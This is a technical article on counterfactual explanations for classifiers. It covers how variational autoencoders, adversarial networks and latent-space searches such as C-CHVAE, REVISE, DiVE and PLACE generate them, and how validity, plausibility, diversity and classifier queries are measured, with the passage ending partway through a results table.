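# Generating counterfactual explanations with variational autoencoders and adversarial networks: validity, sampling and classifier queries

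## Counterfactual explanations, generative models and classifier queries

A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to differ for a classifier to decide otherwise. For example, if a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, the explanation could be that the applicant would have received an offer with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this case in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to argue that people can get a usable account of an automated decision without being told how the model works. They wanted these explanations to help people understand the decision, contest it, and find out what to change before applying again.

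The altered record, with £45,000 as the income, is the counterfactual. The classifier is the trained model that made the decision, and a query is one request for its output on one input. Finding a counterfactual by trial and error can take many queries, and the result may not resemble any real applicant. Researchers have therefore turned to generative models, which learn from data to produce new records that resemble the real ones. The two families relevant here are variational autoencoders and adversarial networks.

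Researchers disagree about how much such a generator should query the classifier. One approach queries it at every step of a search. Another trains a network, called an amortised generator, once on many inputs. The trained network then turns each new input into a counterfactual in a single pass, without further queries. A compromise is to draw several candidates from the generator and use the classifier to check which are valid.

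### The smallest change that flips the decision

Write x for the applicant's record, f for the classifier, y′ for the desired label and x′ for the counterfactual. The task is then:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d is some measure of distance between records. A computer cannot easily search under a hard condition like f(x′) = y′, so Wachter and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They minimised λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), starting with a modest weight λ and raising it until the output came close enough to the target. The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. The other end points need not go to waste, since they can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

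The choice of distance function d matters a good deal. An extra £1,000 of income and an extra year of employment can't be compared until they are on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the absolute change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the feature normally varies, and adding up the results. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median, a rise of £15,000 counts as 1.5. Summing absolute changes also tends to favour solutions that alter only a few features, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

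### Validity, proximity, plausibility and diversity

A counterfactual is valid if the classifier gives it the desired label. Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations*, call the same property correctness and score it 1 if the classifier's label for x′ differs from its label for x, and 0 otherwise. The definitions are equivalent for two classes, but with more than two, a counterfactual can score 1 under the survey's formula without getting the desired label. For a set of counterfactuals, validity is the share that are valid, so three valid counterfactuals out of four give 0.75.

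An invalid counterfactual can harm the person who acts on it. Suppose a generator produced the figure of £45,000, nobody checked it, and the classifier would have approved this applicant only from £52,000. The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again and is refused again. Health applications carry the same risk. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, want explanations to accompany predictions of abnormal blood glucose so that interventions can be applied safely, and they propose counterfactuals to show what would prevent the event. If the counterfactual is invalid, the model will still predict abnormal blood glucose after the patient makes the change.

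Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) argue in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that counterfactuals have the advantage of always being true of the model, because they report its direct outputs, whereas many other explanations rely on a simplified copy. This advantage is lost when a system returns generated counterfactuals without running them through the classifier to check that they are valid. The user then receives only the generator's prediction of the classifier's output. Even a checked counterfactual is true only of the classifier as it was when checked, and Mothilal and colleagues explicitly assume that the model does not change.

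Proximity is how close x′ is to x under the chosen distance. It means little without validity, since the unchanged record has a distance of zero but is useless as a counterfactual. Prado-Romero and colleagues point out that one published objective for graphs has this problem, because it admits the original input as a solution. Average distances are therefore hard to compare between a method that returns only valid outputs and one that also returns invalid ones.

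Plausibility is how likely the counterfactual is under the distribution of real data, often the data of the desired class. Wachter and colleagues got implausible counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They searched for changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but a search using plain squared distance returned students whose race was 0.3 or −1.0. The problem is worse in images, where changes to many pixels, each too small for a person to see, can flip the label. Such images are called adversarial examples. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by purpose and perceptibility, since a counterfactual should make a change that a person can see and understand. The need for plausibility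 is the main reason for using generative models, which can keep the search among records that resemble real ones.

A counterfactual that resembles real data may still describe an impossible change. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give the example of advising an applicant to obtain a master's degree without growing any older. Many people of the applicant's age hold that degree, so the counterfactual is plausible, but the applicant cannot earn one without ageing. Mahajan et al. call the missing property feasibility and argue that it depends on causal knowledge, which data alone cannot supply.

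Diversity is how much the counterfactuals for one input differ from each other. It matters because one counterfactual may require changing something the applicant cannot change, while another is feasible. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE, measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1/(1 + distance between them). For two counterfactuals at distance d, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 when they are identical and 0.75 when d = 1. DiCE searches for the whole set at once, rewarding diversity while penalising distance from the input x and failure to reach the desired label. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still uses this formulation to define a diverse set.

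The survey's formula instead adds up the distances over all ordered pairs and divides by the number of counterfactuals. If every pair lies at distance d, the score is d for a set of two counterfactuals and 9d for a set of ten, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses a record into a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder network, which is trained to rebuild the record from that code. The space of possible codes is the latent space. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced a probabilistic version that can also generate new records. For a record x, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code, rather than a single code. These define a distribution over likely codes, q(z|x). The decoder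 turns any code z into a distribution over records, p(x|z). One generates a new record by drawing z from a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard normal distribution in every coordinate, and decoding it.

Ideally, training would adjust both networks so that the real data become as probable as possible. The probability of a record x, however, is an integral over every code that might have produced it, and for a neural decoder nobody can compute that integral. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that is never larger than log p(x), the evidence lower bound:

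L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, so the first term is high when those codes decode to something like x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here it penalizes the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior. For a single coordinate the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 when μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Without this penalty, the encoder could place the distributions for different inputs far apart, and a code from the gaps between them might decode to nonsense. That would be a serious problem for counterfactuals, since many methods generate them by moving from one code to another.

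The difference log p(x) − L(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the true distribution of codes given x. This divergence is never negative, so L(x) is a lower bound on log p(x).

There remains the problem of training through a random draw. Networks learn by gradient descent, which needs to know how a small change in μ or σ would change the result, and the obvious way of estimating this from random samples is too noisy to be practical. Kingma and Welling's answer, the reparameterisation trick, is to take the randomness from outside:

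z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard bell curve

With μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and a draw of ε = −1.2, the code is z = 2 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 1.4. Raising μ raises z by the same amount, and raising σ changes z at a rate of −1.2, so the gradient can pass through the sampling step to both μ and σ. One draw per record was enough in their experiments, provided each training step averaged over about 100 records. The same formula can later produce several counterfactuals for one applicant with little computation, because each new ε gives a new code, which the decoder turns into a new record.

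A plain variational autoencoder is trained without the bank's classifier, so it learns what applicants look like but not who gets a loan. Kirilenko and colleagues describe two common ways to connect the autoencoder to the classifier. One is to search for a code whose decoded record gets the desired label. The other is to encode x, shift the code and decode the result. Mahajan and colleagues instead included the classifier's prediction in the training objective and gave the encoder and the decoder the desired label as an extra input.

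### Adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, do without an encoder and without a formula for the probability of a record. A generator G turns random noise z into a record. A discriminator D looks at a record and outputs the probability that it came from the real data and not from G. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

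min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first expectation runs over real records and the second over noise. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), the share of records at x that are real. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game reaches its optimum when the two distributions are equal. At that point the best discriminator outputs ½ for every record, and the quantity above equals −log 4.

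That proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. In practice, training alternates between small updates to D and to G, and it can fail in two ways. Early on, D rejects G's crude output so confidently that G gets almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. Later, if G is trained too much without enough updates to D, it can collapse and map many different noise values to the same output. The second failure is more serious for counterfactuals, because someone who draws ten candidates may get ten copies of the same one.

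To explain a decision, the generator has to start from the record being explained. In the conditional form that Kirilenko and colleagues describe, it receives the noise, the original record and the desired label, so that x′ = G(z, x, y′). The discriminator D and the classifier f are both networks that evaluate the output, but D assesses whether a record looks real, while f decides whether the applicant gets the loan. Unless its training includes a separate term for the label, the generator can produce records that look real to D but don't get the desired label from f.

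### Graphs

Much of the evidence on these methods concerns graphs, which consist of vertices and the edges that join them. A molecule is a graph of atoms and bonds, and a social network is one of people and friendships. A common way to hand a graph to a neural network is as an adjacency matrix, a square table with one row and one column per vertex, containing a 1 where an edge joins two vertices and a 0 elsewhere. Three vertices in a line give:

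    0 1 0
    1 0 1
    0 1 0

Suppose a classifier labels graphs by whether they contain a cycle, and this graph has none. Joining the first vertex to the third creates a triangle, so the counterfactual differs by one edge, which changes two entries because the table is symmetric. The distance d is the graph edit distance, which is the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into the other, or the smallest total weight if some edits count more than others.

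The example also shows how a method's design can prevent it from producing a valid counterfactual. Prado-Romero and colleagues note that several explainers only remove edges, and removing edges from a tree cannot create a cycle.

The search space is large. A graph with 32 vertices has 496 possible edges, and one with 116 vertices, the size of the brain networks in the survey's tests, has 6,670. The vertices also have no natural order, so the same graph has many adjacency matrices. If a decoder returns the right graph with its vertices shuffled, it will appear to have changed almost everything until a matching step aligns the two graphs.

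### Counting queries

Prado-Romero and colleagues define the metric "oracle calls" as the number of times the explainer must query the classifier to produce a counterfactual. They, like many other papers, call the classifier an oracle. They count calls separately from runtime because a slow classifier lengthens any explainer's runtime, as do network delays when the two run on different machines. Unlike runtimes, call counts can be compared across different hardware and software. Even so, only one of the fourteen papers whose evaluations the survey tabulates had reported the metric.

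A few papers use "oracle" to mean something other than the classifier. In Mahajan and colleagues' work, the oracle is a user who answers yes or no to whether a proposed change is feasible. They aim for as few oracle queries as possible to save that user's time, which is a different goal from reducing the number of requests to the classifier.

Classifier queries can occur in three places, the first of which is training. *FCx* (2026), a variational autoencoder for tabular data, runs the classifier on each input and on the counterfactual generated from it, and feeds the result into a training loss with seven parts. The input's label can be stored after the first pass through the data, but the generated counterfactual changes as the network learns, so it needs a new query every time.

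The second is search at inference time, when a finished explainer processes a new input. DiCE allows up to 5,000 steps of gradient descent, and each step evaluates every candidate in the set. Generating four counterfactuals for one applicant can therefore take up to 20,000 queries, and the search starts over for the next applicant.

The last use of classifier queries is to check each finished candidate, with one query per candidate. This takes little compute and shows whether a particular suggestion is valid, which an average success rate cannot show. If every candidate fails, the explainer has to sample again or report that it found no counterfactual.

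For N explained cases the total is therefore:

training queries + N × (search queries + checking queries)

A claim that a method needs no queries usually refers only to queries made after training. The survey's benchmark, for example, lists zero calls for the trained methods it tests and mentions their calls during training only in the accompanying text.

Queries also differ in what the classifier returns. With label access, the explainer learns only "approved" or "refused". That is enough for OBS, a search method for brain networks that the survey covers. OBS changes edges at random until the label flips, then undoes as many of the changes as it can while keeping the label flipped. With score access, the classifier also returns its confidence, so the explainer can tell from a rise from 0.31 to 0.38 that a change helped, even though the application is still refused. Gradient access gives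 the direction in which to move every feature at once. GNNAdv, another method in the survey, needs gradients to decide which edges to add or remove. Some classifiers, such as random forests, have no useful gradient, and a bank is unlikely to offer one to an outsider.

A simple count treats every kind of query as equal, though one gradient can be as informative as many labels. It also obscures the access that generators need during training. Mahajan and colleagues' training loss compares the classifier's scores for the different labels, so training the generator by gradient descent requires derivatives through the classifier, which is the most privileged kind of access. Once trained, the generator can produce counterfactuals without querying the classifier.

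## Searching a latent space with the classifier checking each step

An explainer can search the latent space of a variational autoencoder for a code near the applicant's own, querying the classifier on each record it decodes. The decoder tends to keep these candidates realistic, and the explainer can return only records that the classifier labels as approved. Training the autoencoder requires no classifier queries, and the bank can replace its classifier without the autoencoder having to be retrained.

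C-CHVAE and REVISE are the two standard methods for searching a latent space this way. C-CHVAE samples latent codes at random and needs only the classifier's predicted labels, while REVISE follows a gradient through the classifier.

### Growing regions: C-CHVAE

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, designed C-CHVAE for records that mix amounts, counts and categories. Their decoder gives each feature a suitable kind of distribution, such as a Poisson distribution for the number of loans. It rebuilds only the features a person can change. Age and other fixed features keep their original values, but they still influence which records the decoder treats as likely. The task is:

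minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(g(z + δ), x_fixed) ≠ f(x)

where z is the code of the applicant's record, δ is a shift in latent space, g is the decoder and x_fixed holds the fixed features. Because the method measures distance between codes, nobody has to decide how many pounds of income equal a year of employment. The search goes as follows:

1. Encode the record to get z, and query the classifier for the current label.
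2. Draw a set number of random codes within a radius Δr of z.
3. Decode each code, add the fixed features and query the classifier.
4. If any labels have changed, return the record whose code lies closest to z.
5. If none has, draw new codes from the shell between Δr and 2Δr, then from the next shell out, and so on.
6. Once the codes leave the range that the training data occupy, stop and report that no counterfactual fits the data.

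The classifier labels every sample in a region before the search checks whether to stop. If one sample's label differs from the original input's, the classifier still labels the remaining samples in that region, but the search doesn't expand any further.

The default settings in *CCHVAE*, the documentation of one implementation, are 300 candidates per round and a step of 0.1. If the nearest code that decodes to an approved record is 0.62 away, the search has to reach the seventh round, which covers distances from 0.6 to 0.7. Including the query for the original label, that takes 1 + 7 × 300 = 2,101 queries for one applicant, and about 2.1 million for a thousand similar applicants.

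The result depends heavily on the step. The search needs thirteen regions and 3,901 queries with a step of 0.05, but only two regions and 601 queries with a step of 0.5. With the larger step, however, the second region spans 0.5 to 1.0, so few samples fall near 0.62 and the counterfactual will probably be further from the applicant than necessary.

These totals also assume that the samples include an approved record as soon as the search region contains one. If approved records make up a share p of a region, all 300 samples miss them with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1% and 74% when p is 0.1%. After a miss, the search moves outward, so C-CHVAE returns the closest counterfactual it has sampled, which may not be the closest one that exists. Sending the 300 queries in one batch saves time but doesn't reduce their number.

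Pawelczyk and colleagues first tested C-CHVAE on 10,000 artificial points in three clusters, with a classifier that gave the desired label to any point whose second feature exceeded 6. They compared it with growing spheres, which runs a similar search directly on the features, and with AR, an integer-programming method for linear classifiers. Both of these methods changed only the second feature, which moved one of the clusters into an empty corner of the space. C-CHVAE placed most of its counterfactuals in regions that contained data.

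They then used two real credit data sets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC (home-equity loans), with logistic regression as the classifier. They measured whether a counterfactual was an outlier among people the classifier had correctly approved, and whether a chain of short steps could connect it to such a person without leaving the approved region. C-CHVAE did best on both measures and both data sets, and its lead on the outlier measure reached 20 percentage points on Give Me Some Credit.

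The more realistic suggestions were also harder to follow. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured difficulty in percentiles, so moving someone from the 40th to the 95th percentile of income counts as 55. On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE required larger shifts than its rivals, both in total and in the hardest feature. On HELOC, it again required a larger shift in the hardest feature. The comparison covers realism and difficulty but not the number of queries the search used.

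### Following the gradient: REVISE

With gradient access, the search can head straight for the decision boundary instead of sampling at random. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, did this with REVISE, which minimises:

ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ c(x, G(z))

Here G is the decoder, ℓ penalises a score that is far from the desired label y′, and c is the distance between the original record and the decoded one. The search starts at the code of x. At each step it decodes the current code, queries the classifier, and works backwards through the classifier and then the decoder to compute how the loss changes with each coordinate of z. It then moves the code a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and stops when the label flips.

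REVISE requires gradient access, despite the "black-box" in its paper's title, but using gradients can make the search much shorter. A run of 200 steps makes about 200 gradient queries, compared with 2,101 label queries in the example above. Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) proposed a plain gradient search in an autoencoder's latent space as a baseline for judging other counterfactual methods.

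Joshi and colleagues tried REVISE on clients whom a classifier predicted to default on their credit. For one client, an earlier method for linear classifiers recommended raising the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010. REVISE, applied to a linear classifier, spread the change over several features, cutting the months overdue from 12 to about 1 and the months of high spending from 6 to nearly 0.

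With a neural network as the classifier, the suggestion for the same client was inconsistent: it gave the highest bill of the past six months as 1,549 but the most recent bill as 2,060. It also proposed 0.51 overdue payments. The number of overdue payments must be whole, but rounding it creates a new record that the classifier has not labelled. The guarantee of validity covers only the exact record that the classifier tested, so any rounding should come before the last query.

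In the same experiment, Joshi and colleagues varied the weight λ from 0.00001 to 10. With the linear classifier, the average shift in latent space grew about seventyfold, but the average distance between the original and the counterfactual stayed at about 3,607. Most of that distance probably came from the decoder's failure to reproduce the original record rather than from the search.

*CARLA*, a larger comparison by Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, supports this reading. It tested eleven methods on shared data sets and classifiers. REVISE flipped the label every time on the Adult income data and on Give Me Some Credit, for both a neural network and logistic regression. But on Adult with the neural network, an average of 8.65 of its feature changes per person were unnecessary, meaning that undoing any one of them left the new label in place. The average for DiCE, which searches the features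 directly, was 0.53. *CARLA* attributes the many altered features to imprecise reconstruction by the decoder. REVISE also took 3.8 to 8.3 seconds per person, while growing spheres took 0.01.

The decoder also did not always keep the search among people who get the desired label. For each counterfactual, the benchmark measured the share of the five nearest real records that had the desired prediction. On Give Me Some Credit, REVISE scored 1.00 and growing spheres at most 0.49. On Adult with the neural network, REVISE scored only 0.20 and growing spheres 0.30. One possible reason is that the decoder is trained on far fewer examples of the favourable class in Adult, where 24% of people belong to it, than in Give Me Some Credit, where 93% do. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with logistic regression on the same Adult data, REVISE scored 0.62 and growing spheres 0.30.

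### Several counterfactuals for one image: DiVE

REVISE returns a single counterfactual, and C-CHVAE does so by default. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, by Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, introduces DiVE, which finds several for one image to help developers see what a classifier wrongly relies on. For a smile classifier, a counterfactual that adds a smile is trivial because the classifier should respond to smiles, but one that flips the label by changing the hair colour reveals a fault.

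DiVE uses a type of variational autoencoder whose training encourages each latent coordinate to control a separate visual attribute. It encodes the image as z and then learns n shifts, ε₁ to εₙ, together by gradient descent. The loss has three parts. The first penalises each decoded image that does not get the desired output from the classifier. The second keeps each image close to the original and each shift confined to a few coordinates. The third makes the shifts differ:

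L_div = √( Σ cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) ), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

This term is zero when all the shifts are at right angles to one another, and largest when they are parallel. Because of the square, opposite shifts count as identical, so widening a smile and removing it do not count as two different explanations.

Several coordinates can affect the smile, so different shifts may still all alter it. DiVE therefore measures how sensitive the classifier is to each coordinate using the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the label's log-probability. In the most developed version, a clustering step groups coordinates that jointly influence the classifier. Each counterfactual can then change only the coordinates in its own group, which makes the diversity term unnecessary.

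Rodríguez and colleagues tested DiVE on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For a classifier that predicts whether a face is young, they compared DiVE with xGEM+, an earlier latent search that they rebuilt with DiVE's network architecture, and with Progressive Exaggeration, which uses a conditional adversarial network. They used a separate face-recognition network to check whether the attribute itself had changed.

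| Method | Non-trivial counterfactuals | Attributes changed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 5.1% | 3.7 |
| xGEM+ | 18.6% | 6.9 |
| xGEM+ with DiVE's type of autoencoder | 34.6% | 6.7 |
| DiVE | 43.5% | 4.8 |
| DiVE with clustered coordinates | 51.1% | 4.6 |

The better autoencoder accounts for 16 of the roughly 32 percentage points between xGEM+ and the best version of DiVE. DiVE's images were also more realistic. For the smile classifier, DiVE scored 29.4 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, compared with 35.8 for Progressive Exaggeration and 66.9 for xGEM+.

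Even valid counterfactuals can understate a classifier's faults. Rodríguez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not. When DiVE changed faces to get the label "smiling", the apparent gender changed in 22% of cases, although they measured the bias directly as 75%. The rate was 12% with Progressive Exaggeration and 29% with xGEM+.

In a test with images of letters, DiVE still found useful counterfactuals when its autoencoder had been trained on a different set of letters. Like DiCE, it evaluates every counterfactual at each gradient step, so generating four counterfactuals over 200 steps takes 800 gradient queries. Estimating the Fisher information beforehand takes additional queries across a whole data set.

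### When the search fails

A search that tests every candidate can still end without a valid one. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data*, compared their own method with C-CHVAE and REVISE on five data sets and reported these validity rates:

| Data set | C-CHVAE | REVISE | Gaussian-process autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCD (lending) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
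| Give Me Some Credit | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Adult (income) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| FICO (credit) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| LAW (law school) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The explainer can detect and report failed searches, so a rate of 0.72 need not mean that 28% of applicants would receive false advice. But those applicants still get no explanation, even though their searches use the full query budget.

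Success rates also depend on the set-up. REVISE succeeded every time on Adult and Give Me Some Credit in the CARLA benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran it from the same software library, but with the default settings and a different classifier, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap.

Their own method keeps the autoencoder but moves the search back to the features. It looks for a change δ to the record itself:

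minimise ½‖δ‖² − β log p(e(x + δ)) subject to x + δ lying on the decision boundary

where e is the encoder and p is a density that they estimate over the latent codes. The second term draws the search towards codes that are common in the data. A Gaussian process is a flexible model of an unknown function, and Zhang and colleagues approximate it with fixed random cosine features, so that they have only a few weights left to train. The decoder helps to shape the latent space during training but plays no part in the search, which avoids the reconstruction errors that trouble REVISE. Fixing a feature such as age is also easy, since the search can set its change to zero.

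On Adult, the average squared distance from the original was 0.28, compared with 0.80 for C-CHVAE and 0.98 for REVISE. But the classifier in these tests was the method's own encoder with a linear layer on top, so the results do not show how well the method would explain a classifier that a bank already has. Also, a record on the decision boundary is only just approved, so a small change in the classifier could reverse the decision.

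For images, the classifier's gradient may be too small to guide the search. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues note in *Clarity* that an image classifier's output tends to rise steeply in the gap between two classes and then level off near 1. A search can reach this plateau while its image is still in the gap and resembles neither class. The gradient there is close to zero, so the search stalls. In their tests on handwritten digits, a version of REVISE that averaged several classifiers turned some digits into unrealistic or ambiguous shapes, and in one case failed to turn a 3 into an 8.

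Clarity avoids the plateau by training its classifiers on latent codes instead of images. The search then decodes only at the end, and Theobald and colleagues report that it runs about ten times faster. But Clarity can't explain an existing image classifier, because it replaces that classifier with new ones. These were 98% accurate on the digits, compared with 99% for a classifier trained on the images.

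*Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek et al., 2026) describes PLACE, which keeps the original classifier and adds a normalizing flow, an invertible network that can calculate the exact probability density of a code for a given class. REVISE relies on a variational autoencoder, which provides only a lower bound on the probability of a record, so it cannot directly measure whether its search is moving towards typical members of the target class. PLACE rewards codes with a high density in that class, and penalises distance from the original code and visible changes to the image. The search continues until the classifier gives the desired label a probability of 0.55, a small margin beyond the decision boundary.

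PLACE, REVISE and Clarity all reached 100% validity in Lenkiewicz and colleagues' tests, but they differed in quality and time. On handwritten digits, PLACE's counterfactuals had a higher average log density (−120.7) than those from REVISE (−135.7) or Clarity (−134.1). However, they lay slightly further from the originals, and PLACE took 14.4 seconds to run, compared with 0.57 for REVISE.

On CelebA, PLACE preserved the look of the original face far better than REVISE, with a perceptual distance of 0.21 against 0.95. REVISE's latent codes had a higher log density (−1,909 against −1,951), but its images were much less realistic, with a Fréchet distance of 443 against 124. A likely code can evidently decode to a poor image, which weakens the case for using latent density to measure plausibility.

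None of these refinements removes the loop. Shao and Kersting (2022), in *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models*, object that a search may take many steps, each needing at least one evaluation of the model, and that someone has to choose the learning rate, which sets the step size. They replace the loop with two gradient steps, one towards the desired class and one towards records of higher density. The second step ignores the label, so the finished record still needs a query to confirm it is valid.

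*From Search to Sampling* (2025) argues that these search methods make poor recommendations because they train separately for proximity, plausibility and validity, then try to reconcile the three in a new search for every person. It proposes GenRe, a generative model that learns all three goals together during training.

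## Variational autoencoders trained to generate without further queries

A latent search starts from scratch for each applicant, so the classifier's outputs for one refusal do not help with the next. An amortised generator avoids this repetition because it is trained once, using the classifier's outputs for many applicants.

Mahajan and colleagues wanted such a generator because their system updates itself from users' yes-or-no answers about feasibility. The system can update a generator's weights, whereas a method that runs a new optimisation for every input is hard to fine-tune while people are using it.

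Trained generators are also faster than optimising separately for each input. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021) argue in *CounterNet* that such optimisation takes too long on devices such as smartphones. On the Adult income data, they timed Wachter and colleagues' search at 1.4 seconds per person, DiCE at 4.7 seconds, and Mahajan and colleagues' generator at 1.7 milliseconds.

The advantage over a latent search can be much smaller. On Adult, the latent search C-CHVAE always found a valid counterfactual and took 3.3 milliseconds. On a breast-cancer data set, it failed for 38% of inputs and took 434 milliseconds, while the generator took 1.4. Amortisation therefore saves the most time where valid counterfactuals are hard to find.

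The generator also takes time to train, so it is faster overall only when used on enough inputs. In a test on handwritten digits, Mahajan and colleagues spent 173 seconds on training and then 0.033 seconds on each counterfactual. Six versions of an earlier search method had taken between 2 and 13 seconds per image. At those speeds, the generator takes less total time than the fastest version after 86 images and the slowest after 14, though the search times came from another paper and probably from different hardware. On Adult, where they ran both methods themselves, the generator took less total time than a per-input search called CEM after about 40 people.

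### Replacing the reconstruction term

An ordinary variational autoencoder learns by reconstructing its training records, but the records a counterfactual generator should produce are not in the data. The bank's data include people who got loans and people who did not, with no record of how a refused applicant would have to differ for the bank to approve her.

Mahajan and colleagues begin as if such records existed. They want the probability of the right counterfactual x′, given the input x and the desired label y′, to be as high as possible. The code z is unknown, so this probability is an integral over all codes:

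log p(x′|x, y′) = log ∫ q(z|x, y′) · [p(x′, z|x, y′) / q(z|x, y′)] dz

Here q is the encoder's distribution, which appears above and below the line and so cancels out. The integral is now an average over codes drawn from q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), which gives a lower bound:

log p(x′|x, y′) ≥ E[log p(x′|z, x, y′)] − KL(q(z|x, y′) ‖ p(z|x, y′))

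The second term is easy to compute when both distributions are normal. The first cannot be computed, because it needs the true x′. Mahajan and colleagues therefore make two assumptions about the missing record: it probably lies close to x, and it must have the label y′. They put the decoder's own output in the place of x′ and penalise it for breaking either assumption. The training loss becomes:

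E[d(x, x′) + λ H(f(x′), y′)] + KL(q(z|x, y′) ‖ p(z|y′))

where d is a distance, H is a penalty that is high when the classifier prefers another label, and λ sets its weight.

The distance has a standard probabilistic interpretation because the sum of absolute changes is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Laplace density centred on x. The label penalty is a design choice. Because the decoder's output replaces the true counterfactual, the loss no longer bounds the probability of any observed data. It is closer to Wachter and colleagues' objective, a distance plus a penalty for the wrong label. They minimised that objective over x′ separately for each applicant, whereas here a single training run fits the network's weights to minimise the average loss across all applicants.

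The substitution weakens the usual reason to expect realistic outputs from an autoencoder. No term in the loss compares x′ with a person who actually got a loan, so only the distance to x and the narrow latent space can keep x′ close to real records. In the digit test, Mahajan and colleagues measured realism with two other autoencoders, one trained on the target digit and one on the original digit. They divided the first one's reconstruction error by the second's, so a lower ratio means a closer resemblance to the target. Their generator scored 1.07, better than the 1.20 to 1.56 of the search methods, but because the ratio was above 1, its images still fitted the original digit slightly better than the target.

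### The hinge loss and feasibility constraints

The label penalty H is a hinge loss:

H = max{ max over y ≠ y′ of s_y(x′) − s_y′(x′), −β }

where s_y is the classifier's probability for label y. If the classifier gives a decoded record 0.7 for "refused" and 0.3 for "approved", the penalty is 0.4. At 0.45 and 0.55 it is −0.1. With a margin β of 0.2, the penalty stops falling at 0.4 and 0.6, and from there on, training can only improve the other terms. The margin thus asks for approval with some room to spare. One of the versions tuned for Adult had a margin of 0.764, which corresponds to an approval probability of 88%, while another had 0.084, or 54%.

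Mahajan and colleagues tried three additions to make the suggestions feasible. The most demanding uses a causal model that predicts some features from others. If rent depends on income and the counterfactual raises the income, the loss compares the new rent with the rent predicted at the new income, instead of the old rent. Since few people have such a model, a simpler version penalises forbidden changes directly. For age, the penalty is max(0, old age − new age), so it is 3 for a drop from 41 to 38 and zero for any rise.

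The last version learns from the yes-or-no answers. It adds this term for each suggestion x̃ that a user has judged:

(o − exp(−‖x′ − x̃‖²))²

where o is 1 for a feasible suggestion and 0 for an infeasible one. The exponential is 1 when the generator repeats the suggestion exactly and approaches 0 as its output moves away. Training therefore draws the output towards accepted suggestions and pushes it away from rejected ones.

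The Adult test used data altered to make feasibility difficult. The data included only low earners over 35 and high earners under 45, which linked youth with high income, so a generator that followed the data would tend to make people younger. One rule required that age not fall. A stricter rule also required that education not fall and that any increase in education come with an increase in age.

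Every method reached nearly perfect validity, but only about 40% of CEM's counterfactuals were feasible, even though CEM uses an autoencoder to keep its results close to the data. The version with direct penalties did best, and the version that learns from answers satisfied the age rule in nearly 80% of cases after 100 labelled suggestions. Tuning discarded any settings with validity of 90% or less, so the validity figures come from generators already checked against the classifier on held-out data.

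A feasibility rule constrains only the features it mentions. One published example is an unmarried, 41-year-old blue-collar worker whose race is recorded as "Other". The generators with feasibility terms correctly made him older, but all six of their counterfactuals also made him white, married and a white-collar worker. CEM did not change his race or marital status, but twice gave him a master's degree without making him older. The generators' six counterfactuals were also similar to one another, with ages from 44 to 47, so drawing several codes gave him little choice.

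Guo and colleagues later tested the generator on six data sets, using a different classifier and their own tuning:

| Data set | Records | Validity of the generator | Validity of C-CHVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 10,459 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
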